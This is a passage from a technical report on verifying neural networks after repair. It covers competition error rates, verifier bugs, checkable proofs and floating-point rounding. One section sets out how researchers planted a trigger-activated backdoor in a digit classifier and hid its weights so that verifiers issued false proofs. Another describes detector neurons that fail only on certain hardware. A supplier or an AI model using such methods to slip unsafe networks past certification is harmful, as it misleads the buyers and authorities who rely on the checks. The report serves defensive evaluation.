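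| ACT | 799 | 759 | 10 | Distribution shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 | safeNLP (54), three others (4) |
| n2v | 632 | 1,045 | 0 | |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 | 17 benchmarks |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 | Image-generating networks |

These wrong answers include both false proofs and "violated" answers without a valid counterexample. The latter are much less dangerous for a repair loop because running the network exposes them. Agate, an early prototype, is probably an extreme case. It received no credit for any counterexamples, and on safeNLP it had 661 wrong answers where the leading tools found 662 violations. It most likely detected the violations but failed to supply valid inputs for them.

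Assuming the leading verifiers were right, the totals help identify the errors that some of the other tools made. ACT was credited with 46 of the 47 violations on ACAS Xu, so in at least two of its three wrong answers there, it reported "violated" for a property that holds. Among the image-generating networks, SobolBox missed only two violations, and its two wrong answers were on those. Since it answers "proved" on the basis of samples, both are almost certainly false proofs.

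ACT's seven wrong answers on the distribution-shift benchmark all concern networks that violate their property. They could be invalid counterexamples or false proofs, and the chance of false proofs is a reason for caution about the 77 vision transformer queries that ACT reported as proved and α,β-CROWN could not settle.

NeuralSAT's record on safeNLP is similarly unclear. At least 58 of its 86 wrong answers are for properties with a real violation, but the totals don't show how many of these were false proofs. Anyone considering NeuralSAT for a final pass should check the individual answers, which the organisers publish.

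The table probably understates the number of false proofs, because it counts every unrefuted "proved" result as correct. False proofs would matter most on hard queries, where there may be no tool that can refute them.

The scoring also allows more risk than a safety certificate should. The penalty for a wrong answer is 15 times the reward for a correct one, so guessing "proved" raises a tool's expected score whenever the guess is more than 93.75% likely to be right. A tool's total on one benchmark also can't fall below zero, so SuperSimple's 14 wrong answers on SAT ReLU wiped out its points there, but a hundred more wouldn't have lowered its score further. A tool's rank is therefore a poor guide to its soundness, and its wrong answers on similar networks are more informative.

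SAT ReLU is useful for testing a verifier because its answers are known in advance. Its creator generated 50 logical formulas that have a solution and 50 that don't, and encoded each as a small network that violates its property exactly when the formula has a solution. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright got all 100 right. This is encouraging, but the networks contain only one hidden layer of ReLUs, so they can't reveal errors in how a tool handles other layer types.

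### False proofs from a wrong input range

Deng and colleagues found that auto_LiRPA, the library that computes α,β-CROWN's bounds, produced false proofs. It reported some image classifiers as robust to changes in a given number of pixels, even though other tools had already found changes within that limit that made those classifiers give wrong answers. Deng and colleagues therefore left auto_LiRPA out of their comparison.

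The mathematical method is sound, but the implementation has an error. For this type of query, the code assumes that every input value lies between 0 and 1, whatever limits the user specifies. Many image classifiers instead take standardised inputs, computed by subtracting the average brightness from each pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation. With the usual constants for MNIST digits, these inputs range from about −0.42 to 2.82.

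For example, suppose a network takes a single pixel x and outputs 2 − x, which must not be negative. The true range of x extends to 2.82, so the lowest output is 2 − 2.82 = −0.82 and the property fails. If the code assumes that x is at most 1, it computes a lower bound of 1 and reports a proof.

The faulty code handles limits on the number of changed pixels, so the error shouldn't affect properties defined by a box of inputs, such as those for ACAS Xu. But the error resembles the pooling error that SoundnessBench exposed in the same library. In both cases, the code relied on an assumption that holds for many networks and gave no warning when the assumption failed. An established tool may therefore be reliable on standard benchmarks and still be wrong about a network with an unusual layer or input scale.

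ACT can catch errors of this kind with a simple test: it runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that the computed values lie within the verifier's bounds. In the one-pixel example, the bounds for the output would be 1 and 2, but the network outputs −0.8 at x = 2.8. One such value shows that the bounds are wrong, though passing the test doesn't show that they are right everywhere. The test is worth running on the repaired network, with inputs from the corners of the input set as well as its interior.

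### Using a second verifier

A second verifier helps most if it shares little code with the first. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are a weak combination because both have relied on auto_LiRPA and can use the commercial solver Gurobi. PyRAT pairs better with α,β-CROWN. It computes its bounds with zonotopes, geometric shapes that enclose the possible outputs, and had no wrong answers in 2026. CORA also uses zonotopes, and nnenum uses star sets, another representation.

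On small networks, a second opinion takes little time. PyRAT and α,β-CROWN both settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries, typically within seconds. On larger networks, many proofs would remain unconfirmed:

| Benchmark | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Proved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 139 | 139 |
| safeNLP | 418 | 387 |
| CIFAR100 images | 127 | 88 |
| TinyImageNet images | 139 | 75 |

If one tool returns "proved" and the other "violated", running the network on the counterexample usually shows which is right. If the second tool times out, the first tool's proof still stands, but the record should show that only one tool produced it.

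Two verifiers can also agree because they received the same wrong query, or disagree because they read the same file differently. The original VNN-LIB format had no precise grammar, so each tool had its own parser and accepted slightly different files. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and standard parsers. For an important certificate, it is worth having a second person independently write the specification file from the written requirements.

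A verifier's proofs also depend on the software it calls. Deng and colleagues prove that FocusBranch is sound if its mixed-integer solver is sound. FocusBranch called that solver, Gurobi, for 206 of its 2,799 proofs. The others rest only on FocusBranch's own bounds and the code that computes them. Recording which solver contributed to each proof lets users identify the affected proofs if someone later finds a bug.

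### Proofs that a separate program can check

A counterexample is easy to check without trusting the tool that found it. A verifier can make a "proved" result checkable in the same way by writing out its proof for a separate, much simpler program to check.

For f with w = 19, such a proof needs only two pieces. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the outputs of the three ReLUs, then f(x) = 0.2 − 19(r₁ − 2r₂ + r₃).

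- For x from 0 to 0.61, r₂ and r₃ are zero and r₁ is at most x/61. The bracket is therefore at most 0.01.
- For x from 0.61 to 1, r₁ = x − 0.60, r₂ = x − 0.61 and r₃ is at most (38/39)(x − 0.61). The bracket is therefore at most 0.01 − (x − 0.61)/39, which is again at most 0.01.

In both pieces, f(x) ≥ 0.2 − 19 × 0.01 = 0.01. The checker has to confirm that the two pieces cover the whole range from 0 to 1, that each limit on a ReLU is valid and that the sums are right. The check doesn't depend on why the verifier split at 0.61 or how many other splits it tried first.

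For a real network, the verifier may search for hours, while the checker only goes through the pieces that ended up in the proof. There can still be many pieces, so the proof file may be very large. If the checker is correct, a bug in the search can no longer produce an undetected false proof. A checker that compared the input range with the specification would have rejected the false proofs that Deng and colleagues found. A checker can also use exact fractions, which avoids false proofs caused by rounding in the verifier's arithmetic.

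A checker can't confirm that the specification expresses what its author meant, or that the file it reads is the one that will be deployed. Checkable proofs are also not yet standard. Ladner and colleagues cite research on them going back to 2022 and describe requiring them in the competition as a longer-term goal.

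## How rounding makes a proof false

Rounding errors are usually tiny, but if they make the satisfaction function negative at even one input, a proof about the real-valued model is false for the deployed network.

### Floating-point numbers and the order of addition

A floating-point number has a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent that sets its size. Single precision (32 bits) keeps 24 of these binary digits and double precision (64 bits) keeps 53. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, note that single precision is the usual default in PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used machine-learning libraries. Specialised chips may use formats with 16 or 8 bits.

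Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of significant digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. In single precision the gap is about 0.00000006 just below 1, but 2 between 2²⁴ (16,777,216) and 2²⁵. Single precision therefore can't represent 2²⁴ + 1. It lies halfway between two numbers that can be represented, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 2²⁴. A program that adds 1 to 2²⁴ and then subtracts 2²⁴ gets 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

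The order of the additions matters too:

| Calculation | Single precision | Double precision |
|---|---|---|
| (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ | 0 | 1 |
| (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1 − 2²⁴) + 2²⁴ | 1 | 1 |

Double precision has the same problem from 2⁵³ upwards. In BFloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant bits, it starts at 256. Every neuron adds its weighted inputs and a bias, so every program that runs a network has to choose the order in which to add them.

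Rounding can also break a property when no large numbers are involved. The activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x rises if it is computed exactly. Manino and colleagues give two inputs for which it decreases in single precision. At 15 the result is 0.9375, and at about 15.0000029 it is 0.93749994. Adding 1 to the second input gives a number just above 16, where the gaps between single-precision numbers are twice as wide. The denominator rounds up, which lowers the quotient by more than the larger numerator raises it. A proof that the real-valued SoftSign never decreases is therefore false for the program.

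### Two different faults

Rounding can make a proof false in two ways. Errors in the verifier's own arithmetic can lead it to certify a property that the real-valued model doesn't have. The verifier can also be right about the real-valued model while the deployed network, because of rounding, computes something else. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1, but evaluating it from left to right in 32-bit floating point gives 0. This error can cause the first problem if the verifier makes it, and the second if the deployed network does.

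Some researchers call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its bounds always contain the network's exact output, despite rounding in the verifier's own calculations. They call it *practically sound* if its bounds contain every output that the deployed network can produce. A theoretically sound verifier can still give a false proof, because the deployed network also rounds and its output may fall outside the bounds.

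Both faults can occur when the verifier and the deployed program work as their developers intended, unlike the pooling error in auto_LiRPA, which was a programming bug.

### Weights that mislead a mixed-integer solver

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) produced the first fault in MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier by Tjeng and colleagues. MIPVerify relies on a solver that computes in floating point.

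Their simplest network has one input x in [0, 1] and a chain of four neurons. With one of their settings, it computes

A = ReLU(x − 0.5)
B = ReLU(1 − 3A)
C = ReLU(ωB − ω + 1), with ω = 10¹⁷
D = ReLU(1 − 2C).

C is the score of the first class, and D is the score of the second. For x up to 0.5, A is 0 and B is 1, so C = ω − ω + 1 = 1, D = 0 and the first class wins. Just above 0.5, B drops slightly below 1. Multiplying this drop by ω makes the input to C very negative, so C is 0, D is 1 and the second class wins.

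If a program adds the 1 to ω before it subtracts ω, the 1 is lost to rounding. C is then 0 for every x, and the second class appears to win everywhere. Zombori and colleagues assume that the running network adds the bias last, which gives the right answer. The solver, however, rearranges the equations by its own rules, many of them proprietary, and a user has little control over the order of its additions.

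The bounds that MIPVerify computes before the main search may make this worse. If the computed upper bound on C's input is 0, MIPVerify treats C as a constant zero and drops it from the problem. The experiments don't show at which step the 1 was lost.

Zombori and colleagues used MIPVerify to check whether any x in [0, 1] gets a different class from x = 0.75. About half of the values in that interval do. They tested 500 values for the slope in B, each with 17 values of ω from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁷⁰, and ran all 8,500 combinations with Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK. Every solver ruled out the existence of such an x in every combination.

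These errors are too large to count as borderline cases. With D − C as the satisfaction function, the true margin is −1, while a network in which C is always 0 has a margin of +1. An optimal verifier with the same fault would also report a large margin, so such a result does not rule out this kind of error.

A weight of 10¹⁷ is easy to notice, but the network's creator can hide it. Zombori and colleagues spread each large weight over 20 or 50 extra layers, so that the weights along the chain multiply to ω. For ω = 2⁵⁴, the average weight is about 6.5 with 20 layers and 2.1 with 50. MIPVerify still gave false proofs for every combination with a larger ω. At 2⁵⁴, it gave false proofs with all three solvers for between 92% and 99% of the networks, depending on the number of layers and the slope.

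### Attaching a hidden behaviour

The small network becomes dangerous when someone uses it as a switch inside a larger one. Zombori and colleagues attached it to a digit classifier that its creators had trained to be robust. The result has a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that starts when the input contains a particular pattern. It works as follows:

1. The switch outputs 1 when the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. This pixel is 0 in every MNIST image, so the switch stays off on the whole dataset.
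2. The network adds 1,000 to each of the ten class scores, which makes them all positive, and then makes two copies of them. In the second copy, every score moves up by one digit, so the score for 3 becomes the score for 4.
3. The network subtracts 2,000 from one copy, and a ReLU turns all of its scores into zeros. This removes the shifted copy when the switch is off and the original copy when it is on.
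4. The last layer adds the two copies, so only the remaining one affects the answer.

The classifier keeps its accuracy of 98.11% on the test images. But it classifies every 3 as a 4 and every 9 as a 0 when the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05. The same method could have attached any other behaviour.

They then verified robustness to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The trigger needs a change of only slightly more than 0.05, so every correctly classified image has a violation. MIPVerify with Gurobi reported violations for 4.38% of the images, the same share as for the classifier without the backdoor. The correct figure is 100%, so 9,562 of the 10,000 MNIST test images received false proofs.

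The authors also ran other verifiers on the same classifier, with little or no tuning:

| Verifier | Images tested | False proofs | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurify | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| nnenum | 980 | 180 | 800 |
| RefinePoly | 980 | 33 | 947 |

Neurify's result may be due to its implementation, since some of its bounds were infinite or undefined. The result for RefinePoly is more worrying. It is part of ERAN, the verifier that SpecRepair uses, and combines a mixed-integer solver with DeepPoly, which is designed to allow for floating-point rounding. Adding a solver that doesn't allow for rounding can therefore undo DeepPoly's protection. ReluVal, which uses interval arithmetic, gave no false proofs on the four-neuron network, but it couldn't process the classifier. The authors suspect that a similar attack on its implementation is possible.

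Simple attacks did better than the verifiers here. PGD with 40 steps found violations for more than 30% of the images. The switch provides no useful gradient, but the original classifier's gradient happened to point towards a brighter top left pixel. Another attack, which starts from a random point and moves towards the original image, found violations for more than 90%. A loop that runs an attack before the verifier would have found this backdoor.

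A more complicated trigger defeats both attacks. Zombori and colleagues made the switch depend on a 3 × 3 block of pixels, with about half of them above 0.05 and the rest below. Both attacks then succeeded on fewer than 3% of the images, as they had on the classifier without a backdoor. The paper gives no verification results for this version, but MIPVerify seems likely to give false proofs for it too, because the switch uses the same sum. If so, a loop with both an attack and a verifier would accept the network.

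### Inputs at the limit of verified robustness

The networks above contain weights that ordinary training is unlikely to produce. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that MIPVerify can also give false proofs for networks without such weights. They trained two small convolutional classifiers, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR10, using PGD to make them robust. MIPVerify could prove robustness to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel for 94.63% of the MNIST images, and to changes of up to 2/255 for 44.73% of the CIFAR10 images.

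Jia and Rinard used the fact that rounding makes the output jump about when the input changes very slightly. They changed one pixel by up to a millionth and observed irregular changes in the class scores, even though no ReLU had switched on or off. These jumps can change the predicted class only if the two highest scores are almost equal. Their search therefore looks for such a case first:

1. Take an image for which the verifier proves robustness, and darken it by multiplying every pixel by the same factor. Use binary search to find a factor at which the verifier still proves robustness, although lowering the factor by less than 10⁻⁷ makes the proof fail.
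2. Around this darkened image, find the allowed input at which the correct class has almost the smallest lead. To do so, require the lead to exceed a threshold, and adjust the threshold until the verifier only just fails to prove the property. The counterexample it returns is the input to use.
3. Run the actual network on this input and add random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of pixels. Keep each change that reduces the lead. Stop after 1,000 rounds, and count a success if the lead has become negative.

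Each success is an input that the running network misclassifies even though the verifier proved that no such input exists. The search also checks that the input lies within the allowed box in both single and double precision, so the successes don't depend on a tolerance at the edge of the box.

Jia and Rinard tried 32 images from each dataset on five implementations of the convolutional layers, all available in PyTorch. The table gives the number of successes out of 32:

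| Implementation | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR10. Winograd convolution, which needs fewer multiplications but rounds less accurately, accounts for 32 of the successes. The weights were the same in every row of a column, so a proof can be false on one implementation while nobody finds a violation on another.

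Many of the failures are weak evidence about rounding, because the verifier often ran out of time in the second step and left the search with an input where the correct class still had a large lead. The search succeeded in all 35 cases where the lead on the running network was below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷. In 18 of these, the verifier's counterexample was already misclassified before any random changes.

This experiment doesn't fully separate the two faults. Gurobi works in double precision and makes errors, while the PyTorch networks work in single precision and make larger ones. Errors from either could explain a disagreement of 10⁻⁷.

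Jia and Rinard chose the brightness of each image so that the proof would only just succeed. An ordinary image is rarely so close to the limit, so 82 out of 320 does not mean that a quarter of all robustness proofs are false. They also tested CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses linear bounds. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. Its loose bounds happened to leave enough room for rounding errors.

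Proofs that only just succeed are common in repair loops, though, because a loop that changes the weights as little as the constraints allow tends to stop at a margin of almost zero. In the first example with the three-neuron network f, retraining lowered w to 20 and left a margin of exactly 0. Jia and Rinard had to search for inputs with such small margins, but a repair can create them by accident.

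### When the deployed network computes something else

Better arithmetic in the verifier can't remove the second fault. Suppose a verifier computes everything exactly. It still needs to know which calculation the deployed network performs, and the network file doesn't contain this information. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, list several reasons why the calculation can vary:

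- ONNX, the usual file format for verification, doesn't specify the order of operations.
- Processors split long sums into parts that run in parallel, and the way they combine the parts can vary.
- Libraries choose between convolution algorithms automatically, depending on the workload.
- Some programs merge neighbouring layers to save time, which changes the intermediate results.

There are too many possible orders of addition to test them all. A program can add 100 numbers one at a time in more than 10¹⁵⁷ orders, and parallel addition allows many more groupings.

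A network can contain a neuron that detects how its environment rounds. Take the repaired network f with w = 19, whose lowest output is 0.01, and add two neurons:

p = ReLU(2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴)
d = ReLU(1 − p).

The new output is f(x) − 0.3d. In the real-valued model, p is 1 and d is 0, so the network still satisfies f(x) ≥ 0 with a margin of 0.01. A verifier that returns "proved" is therefore right about this model. The same is true in double precision. If the network runs in single precision and adds from left to right, p is 0 and d is 1. The output is then −0.1 on the flat parts and −0.29 at the bottom of the dip, so every input violates the property.

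Whether this happens depends only on the deployment. If the single-precision program subtracts the two large numbers first, p is 1 and the network works correctly. The network could therefore pass every test on a developer's computer and then fail on the device that uses it.

Interval arithmetic can miss such differences even when it allows for rounding at every step. A careful implementation rounds the lower end of each range down and the upper end up, so the range always contains the exact result. But the range depends on the order in which the verifier adds. Suppose the verifier works in single precision and computes 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ first. The result is exactly 0, and adding 1 gives exactly 1. No rounding occurs, so the range for p is [1, 1], which excludes the deployed network's value of 0.

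If the verifier had used the deployed network's order of operations, 2²⁴ + 1 would have given the range [2²⁴, 2²⁴ + 2], and subtracting 2²⁴ would have left [0, 2], which contains both 0 and 1. A difference in number format causes the same problem, because a verifier that works in double precision gets [1, 1] in any order. Such interval bounds are theoretically sound, since they always contain the exact value, but not practically sound.

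Researchers have built image classifiers with detector neurons of this kind. With the same weights and test images, accuracy was 98.11% in one environment and 0.11% in another. The researchers also tested several well-known verifiers on such networks. Every verifier failed the test in which the detector responds to the number format, and every one failed Order3, a test based on the order of addition. Some of these verifiers failed even though they handle their own rounding correctly.

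Jia and Rinard's second experiment uses a subtler difference between the verifier and the running network. When a group of ReLUs is active on the whole input set, the layers around them form one linear function. Verifiers save time by multiplying these layers' weights together in advance, while the running network computes one layer after another. The two calculations give the same result in exact arithmetic but round differently.

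To exploit rounding errors, Jia and Rinard built a small network with random weights and a final neuron u. They set u's bias so that u's input is 0 at one point of the allowed box and negative everywhere else. The network chooses a class by comparing u's output with a constant score of 10⁻⁷. CROWN proved that u is never active, which implies that the constant is always larger and the class never changes. On each of the five implementations, a random search found an input where rounding made u's output exceed 10⁻⁷ and so changed the class.

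Scores this small would look suspicious, but further layers can multiply their difference by 10⁷ and limit the result to the range from −2 to 2. Several layers that each multiply by 10 would hide the large factor. A rounding error of a ten-millionth then appears as an ordinary difference between scores.

### How often this happens in ordinary retraining

None of these experiments measures how often repairs end with a false certificate. Most use networks that researchers built to deceive a verifier, so they show that such networks can exist. The exception is Jia and Rinard's first experiment, which used ordinary training but chose inputs as close to the limit as possible. Murray (2026) tested a different kind of verifier in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. He likewise refuted certificates of ordinary networks only for minuscule input changes, but he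 refuted some for changes of standard size after he altered the weights.

Manino and colleagues write that numerical discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of verifiers' safety proofs. This claim seems too strong for ordinary networks with a clear margin. For f with w = 19, single-precision errors are around a millionth and the margin is 0.01, so an error would have to be thousands of times larger to break the property. With w = 20, the margin is 0, so any error in the wrong direction breaks it.

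Some evidence suggests that numerical errors affect verifiers even without an attacker. Jia and Rinard cite earlier reports that Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally gave incorrect results on large benchmarks, and that MIPVerify returned undefined values on pruned networks. Rounding can also cause false alarms. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, researchers have found competition benchmarks on which a verifier reported a counterexample that did not exist in the floating-point network.

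Ordinary training doesn't usually produce a pair of enormous weights that cancel exactly, so in a repair that wasn't designed to fool the verifier, a false certificate most likely comes from a margin close to zero. The violation would then usually be small too, at least in the network's scores. But even a tiny change in the scores can change a classifier's answer, as the repair of the ACAS Xu network N₂,₇ showed on a larger scale.

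### Who could exploit a false certificate

The risk is greater when the network to be repaired comes from a third party. Jia and Rinard describe a buyer who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept an untrusted network, and a supplier who hides the network's faults from that verifier. Zombori and colleagues consider a public authority that certifies AI systems, where the attacker could be the company applying for the certificate because it wants to sell an unsafe product. The company also controls how the finished product runs the network, including the order of additions.

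Retraining may not remove such a backdoor, because it may never change the large weights that have to cancel exactly. On an ordinary image, the input to neuron C is far below zero, so C outputs 0 and its gradient is zero. Neurons A and B affect the answer only through C, so plain gradient descent leaves their weights unchanged too. Weight decay, which shrinks weights a little at each step, may break the cancellation. Without weight decay, retraining affects the backdoor only if the loop finds an input that triggers it, and a verifier that gives false proofs won't supply one.

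Rounding can stop retraining from changing the large weights even when their gradient isn't zero. Near 10¹⁷, neighbouring double-precision numbers are 16 apart, so an update smaller than 8 has no effect. Methods that change only the output layer, such as the one by Goldberger and colleagues, leave any switch in earlier layers intact. If the base network already appears to satisfy the specification, the loop stops without retraining it.

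The supplier doesn't need access to the buyer's system afterwards. For the digit classifier, anyone who knows the trigger and can change a few pixels can activate the backdoor. A detector neuron doesn't need a special input, because it responds to the environment. Its creator only has to predict the buyer's hardware or number format. Someone who can change the software after certification could also activate it deliberately.

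An attacker who controls only the inputs has far fewer options. The network's weights are fixed and haven't been tampered with, so the attacker has to find an input where the margin is smaller than the rounding error, as Jia and Rinard did. They called the verifier repeatedly for each image and had to run the same implementation as the target. The attack is realistic only if the attacker has a copy of the network and can choose its inputs very precisely. A supplier who chooses the weights can avoid this work by building the violation into the network before the repair begins.

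## Obtaining a certificate that covers the deployed network

A proof about the real-valued model also holds for the deployed network if the margin is larger than any error that rounding can cause. Retraining can enlarge the margin, and the weights and the number format determine a bound on the error. For a small network, comparing the margin with this bound is often the easiest way to certify the deployed network.

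### Why retraining leaves little margin

The retraining penalty has no effect once s reaches zero at a counterexample, and where the original loss conflicts with the property, that loss lowers s again. A repaired network will therefore tend to have a margin close to zero, although a large gradient step can overshoot and leave a larger one. This is an inference from the form of the penalty, not a measured result.

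For the three-neuron network f, setting w = 20 gives a margin of exactly 0. The constants 0.60, 0.61 and 0.2 have no exact binary representation, so a computer stores slightly different numbers. At the stored value of 0.61, the output is about −1.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision, which violates the property, and about +1.9 × 10⁻⁷ in single precision, which satisfies it. With a margin of 0, rounding can therefore determine whether the property holds, and higher precision doesn't guarantee that it will. With w = 19, the margin is 0.01, and the output at this input is about 0.01 in both formats.

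### A rounding bound for the example network

In the standard error model, which Murray also uses, each basic operation returns the exact result times 1 + δ, where |δ| is at most the *unit roundoff* u. If the program rounds to nearest, u equals 2⁻ᵖ for a format with p significant binary digits. Multiplications with results extremely close to zero can have a further absolute error, which is too small to matter for f.

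For w = 19, the program computes

f(x) = 0.2 − 19r₁ + 38r₂ − 19r₃,

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the outputs of the three ReLUs. The calculation below makes these assumptions:

- The input x is between 0 and 1, and the format can represent it exactly.
- The program stores 0.60, 0.61, 0.62 and 0.2 as the nearest available numbers. It can store 19 and 38 exactly.
- It rounds every operation to nearest and may add the four terms in any order.
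- No value is too large for the format. The largest here is about 15.

The errors come from three places:

1. Hidden neurons. Storing a threshold t changes it by at most u · t, and subtracting it from x adds an error of at most about u(x − t). Together these are at most u · x, and so at most u. The output weights multiply the three errors by 19, 38 and 19, which gives 76u.
2. Products. At x = 1, the three products are 7.6, 14.82 and 7.22, or 29.64 in total. Each goes through one multiplication and at most three additions, so the error is at most 4 × 29.64u = 118.56u.
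3. The constant 0.2. The program rounds it once to store it and at most three more times in additions, which gives 0.8u.

The total is 195.36u, not counting products of two or more rounding errors. Rounding it up to 196u leaves enough room for them.

| Format | Unit roundoff u | Bound of 196u | Smaller than the margin of 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double precision | 2⁻⁵³ | 0.00000000000002 | Yes |
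| Single precision | 2⁻²⁴ | 0.000012 | Yes |
| Half precision (16 bits) | 2⁻¹¹ | 0.096 | No |

In single precision, the deployed network's output is therefore at least 0.00998 for every input. The bound is inconclusive for half precision because it assumes that every error is as large as possible and has the worst sign.

The property also holds in half precision. There are only 15,361 half-precision numbers from 0 to 1, so a program can try them all. The smallest output is 118/8192, or about 0.0144, at x = 1249/2048. Such an exhaustive test is a proof for networks with a single input, and Manino and colleagues use brute force to establish the right answers for part of their benchmark. Exhaustive testing isn't feasible for the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs.

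A more careful bound can prove the half-precision case too. The first improvement is to analyse the constants that the half-precision program stores, instead of counting their rounding as an error. The real-valued model with these constants has a margin of 0.0144. The second is to split the input range at the third stored threshold, about 0.62:

| Range of x | Lowest output of the stored network in exact arithmetic | Rounding bound in half precision |
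|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.62 | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| 0.62 to 1 | 0.209 | 0.073 |

The lowest output exceeds the rounding bound on both pieces. The single bound failed because it combined the large products at x = 1 with the small margin at x = 0.61, although these occur at different inputs. A verifier that uses branch and bound already splits the input set, so it could compute a rounding bound for each piece.

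### When a larger margin is not enough

Jia and Rinard warn against relying on a safety margin, such as proving robustness to changes of 0.1 but claiming it only for changes up to 0.09999. They argue that the verifier's error may be much larger than this margin, and that a supplier can add layers that multiply the scores and any rounding errors in them.

The objection is right about a margin that someone picks by feel, but a computed bound grows with the weights. In the detector neuron p = ReLU(2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴), for example, the absolute values of the three numbers add up to about 2²⁵. Each number goes through at most two additions, so the error in p can reach 2 × 2⁻²⁴ × 2²⁵ = 4 in single precision. The output f(x) − 0.3d can then be wrong by about 1.2. A margin of 0.01 is much smaller than this, so the certificate is correctly refused.

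The bound covers rounding in the network but not in the verifier's own calculations. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Marabou, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the tools that assume real arithmetic for both. He names PyRAT as a tool that rounds its intervals outward. Using PyRAT for the last pass, with the margin above the rounding bound, would therefore account for both kinds of rounding error.

### Murray's certifier

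Murray built a certifier for classifiers on the same principle. It proves that every input within Euclidean distance ε of a given input x gets the same class as x.

The proof about the real-valued model uses a *Lipschitz constant* L, an upper bound on how fast the predicted class's lead over another class can change as the input moves. The certificate holds if the lead over every other class at x is greater than L · ε. For example, if the lead is 0.50, L is 1.2 and ε is 0.3, the lead can fall by at most 0.36, so the class can't change. The check takes milliseconds, but L usually overstates how fast the lead falls, so the method fails to certify some robust inputs.

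This caution might leave enough room for rounding. Murray tested whether it does on an earlier certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which computes in exact fractions and has formally verified code, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network. He used three networks that classify MNIST digits, Fashion MNIST clothing images and CIFAR-10 colour images, all running in single precision.

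The first search could vary both the image and ε. It found false certificates for all three networks, and Murray stopped it after 30 for each. The values of ε were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. They grew with the unit roundoff, reaching 0.009 in half precision.

The second search was closer to normal use. It ran PGD, with five restarts of 200 steps, on test images that the certifier had certified at each network's standard ε (0.3, 0.25 and 0.141). Each candidate had to be a valid image with 8-bit pixel values. The search found no counterexamples to the certificates on any of the three networks. The rounding errors were tiny, and most images passed the certifier's test comfortably.

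Murray then altered the MNIST network's weights to add 1,000,000 to the input of every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancel it in the output layer. The change barely affects the real-valued model. In single precision, though, neighbouring numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so the hidden values lose most of their detail. The rounding errors in the scores grew by about six orders of magnitude, while accuracy on the test images fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%.

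The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and the same kind of search refuted 24 of these certificates. The other two networks did worse:

| Altered network | Constant added | Certificates refuted | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000,000 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 3,000,000 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000,000 | 370 | 7.9% |

These are minimum counts, since the search can miss violations. They are small compared with those for the backdoors that Zombori and colleagues built, but the alteration is also much cruder, and nobody had to design a trigger.

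### Adding the rounding bound to the check

Murray's own certifier requires

observed lead − L · ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

for every other class. E₁ bounds the rounding error in the lead at x itself, and E₂ bounds it at every other input within ε. Both are necessary because the Lipschitz constant applies only to the real-valued model. The argument starts from the lead that the deployed network computes at x and subtracts E₁ to get a lower bound on the exact lead there. It subtracts L · ε to reach any nearby input, and then E₂ to return to what the deployed network computes at that input. In the example above, 0.14 of the lead remains after subtracting L · ε. If E₁ and E₂ are 0.02 and 0.03, the certificate stands. If they are 0.07 and 0.08, it doesn't.

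The certifier computes these bounds one layer at a time. It first checks that no value in the layer can exceed the largest number in the format. It then multiplies the previous layer's error bound by the most that the current layer's weights can stretch any vector, with a small correction for rounding. Finally, it adds the layer's own rounding error, which grows with the size of the values and the number of terms in each sum. The bound holds whatever order the terms are added in.

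This worst case can be far above the actual error. Before deployment, a user can also run the network in double precision and measure how far the single-precision values differ from it. Murray uses these measurements to tighten the bounds without losing soundness. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that each version certifies:

| Network | No allowance for rounding | Worst-case bound | Bound with measurements |
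|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS (particle physics data) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST characters, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST characters, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

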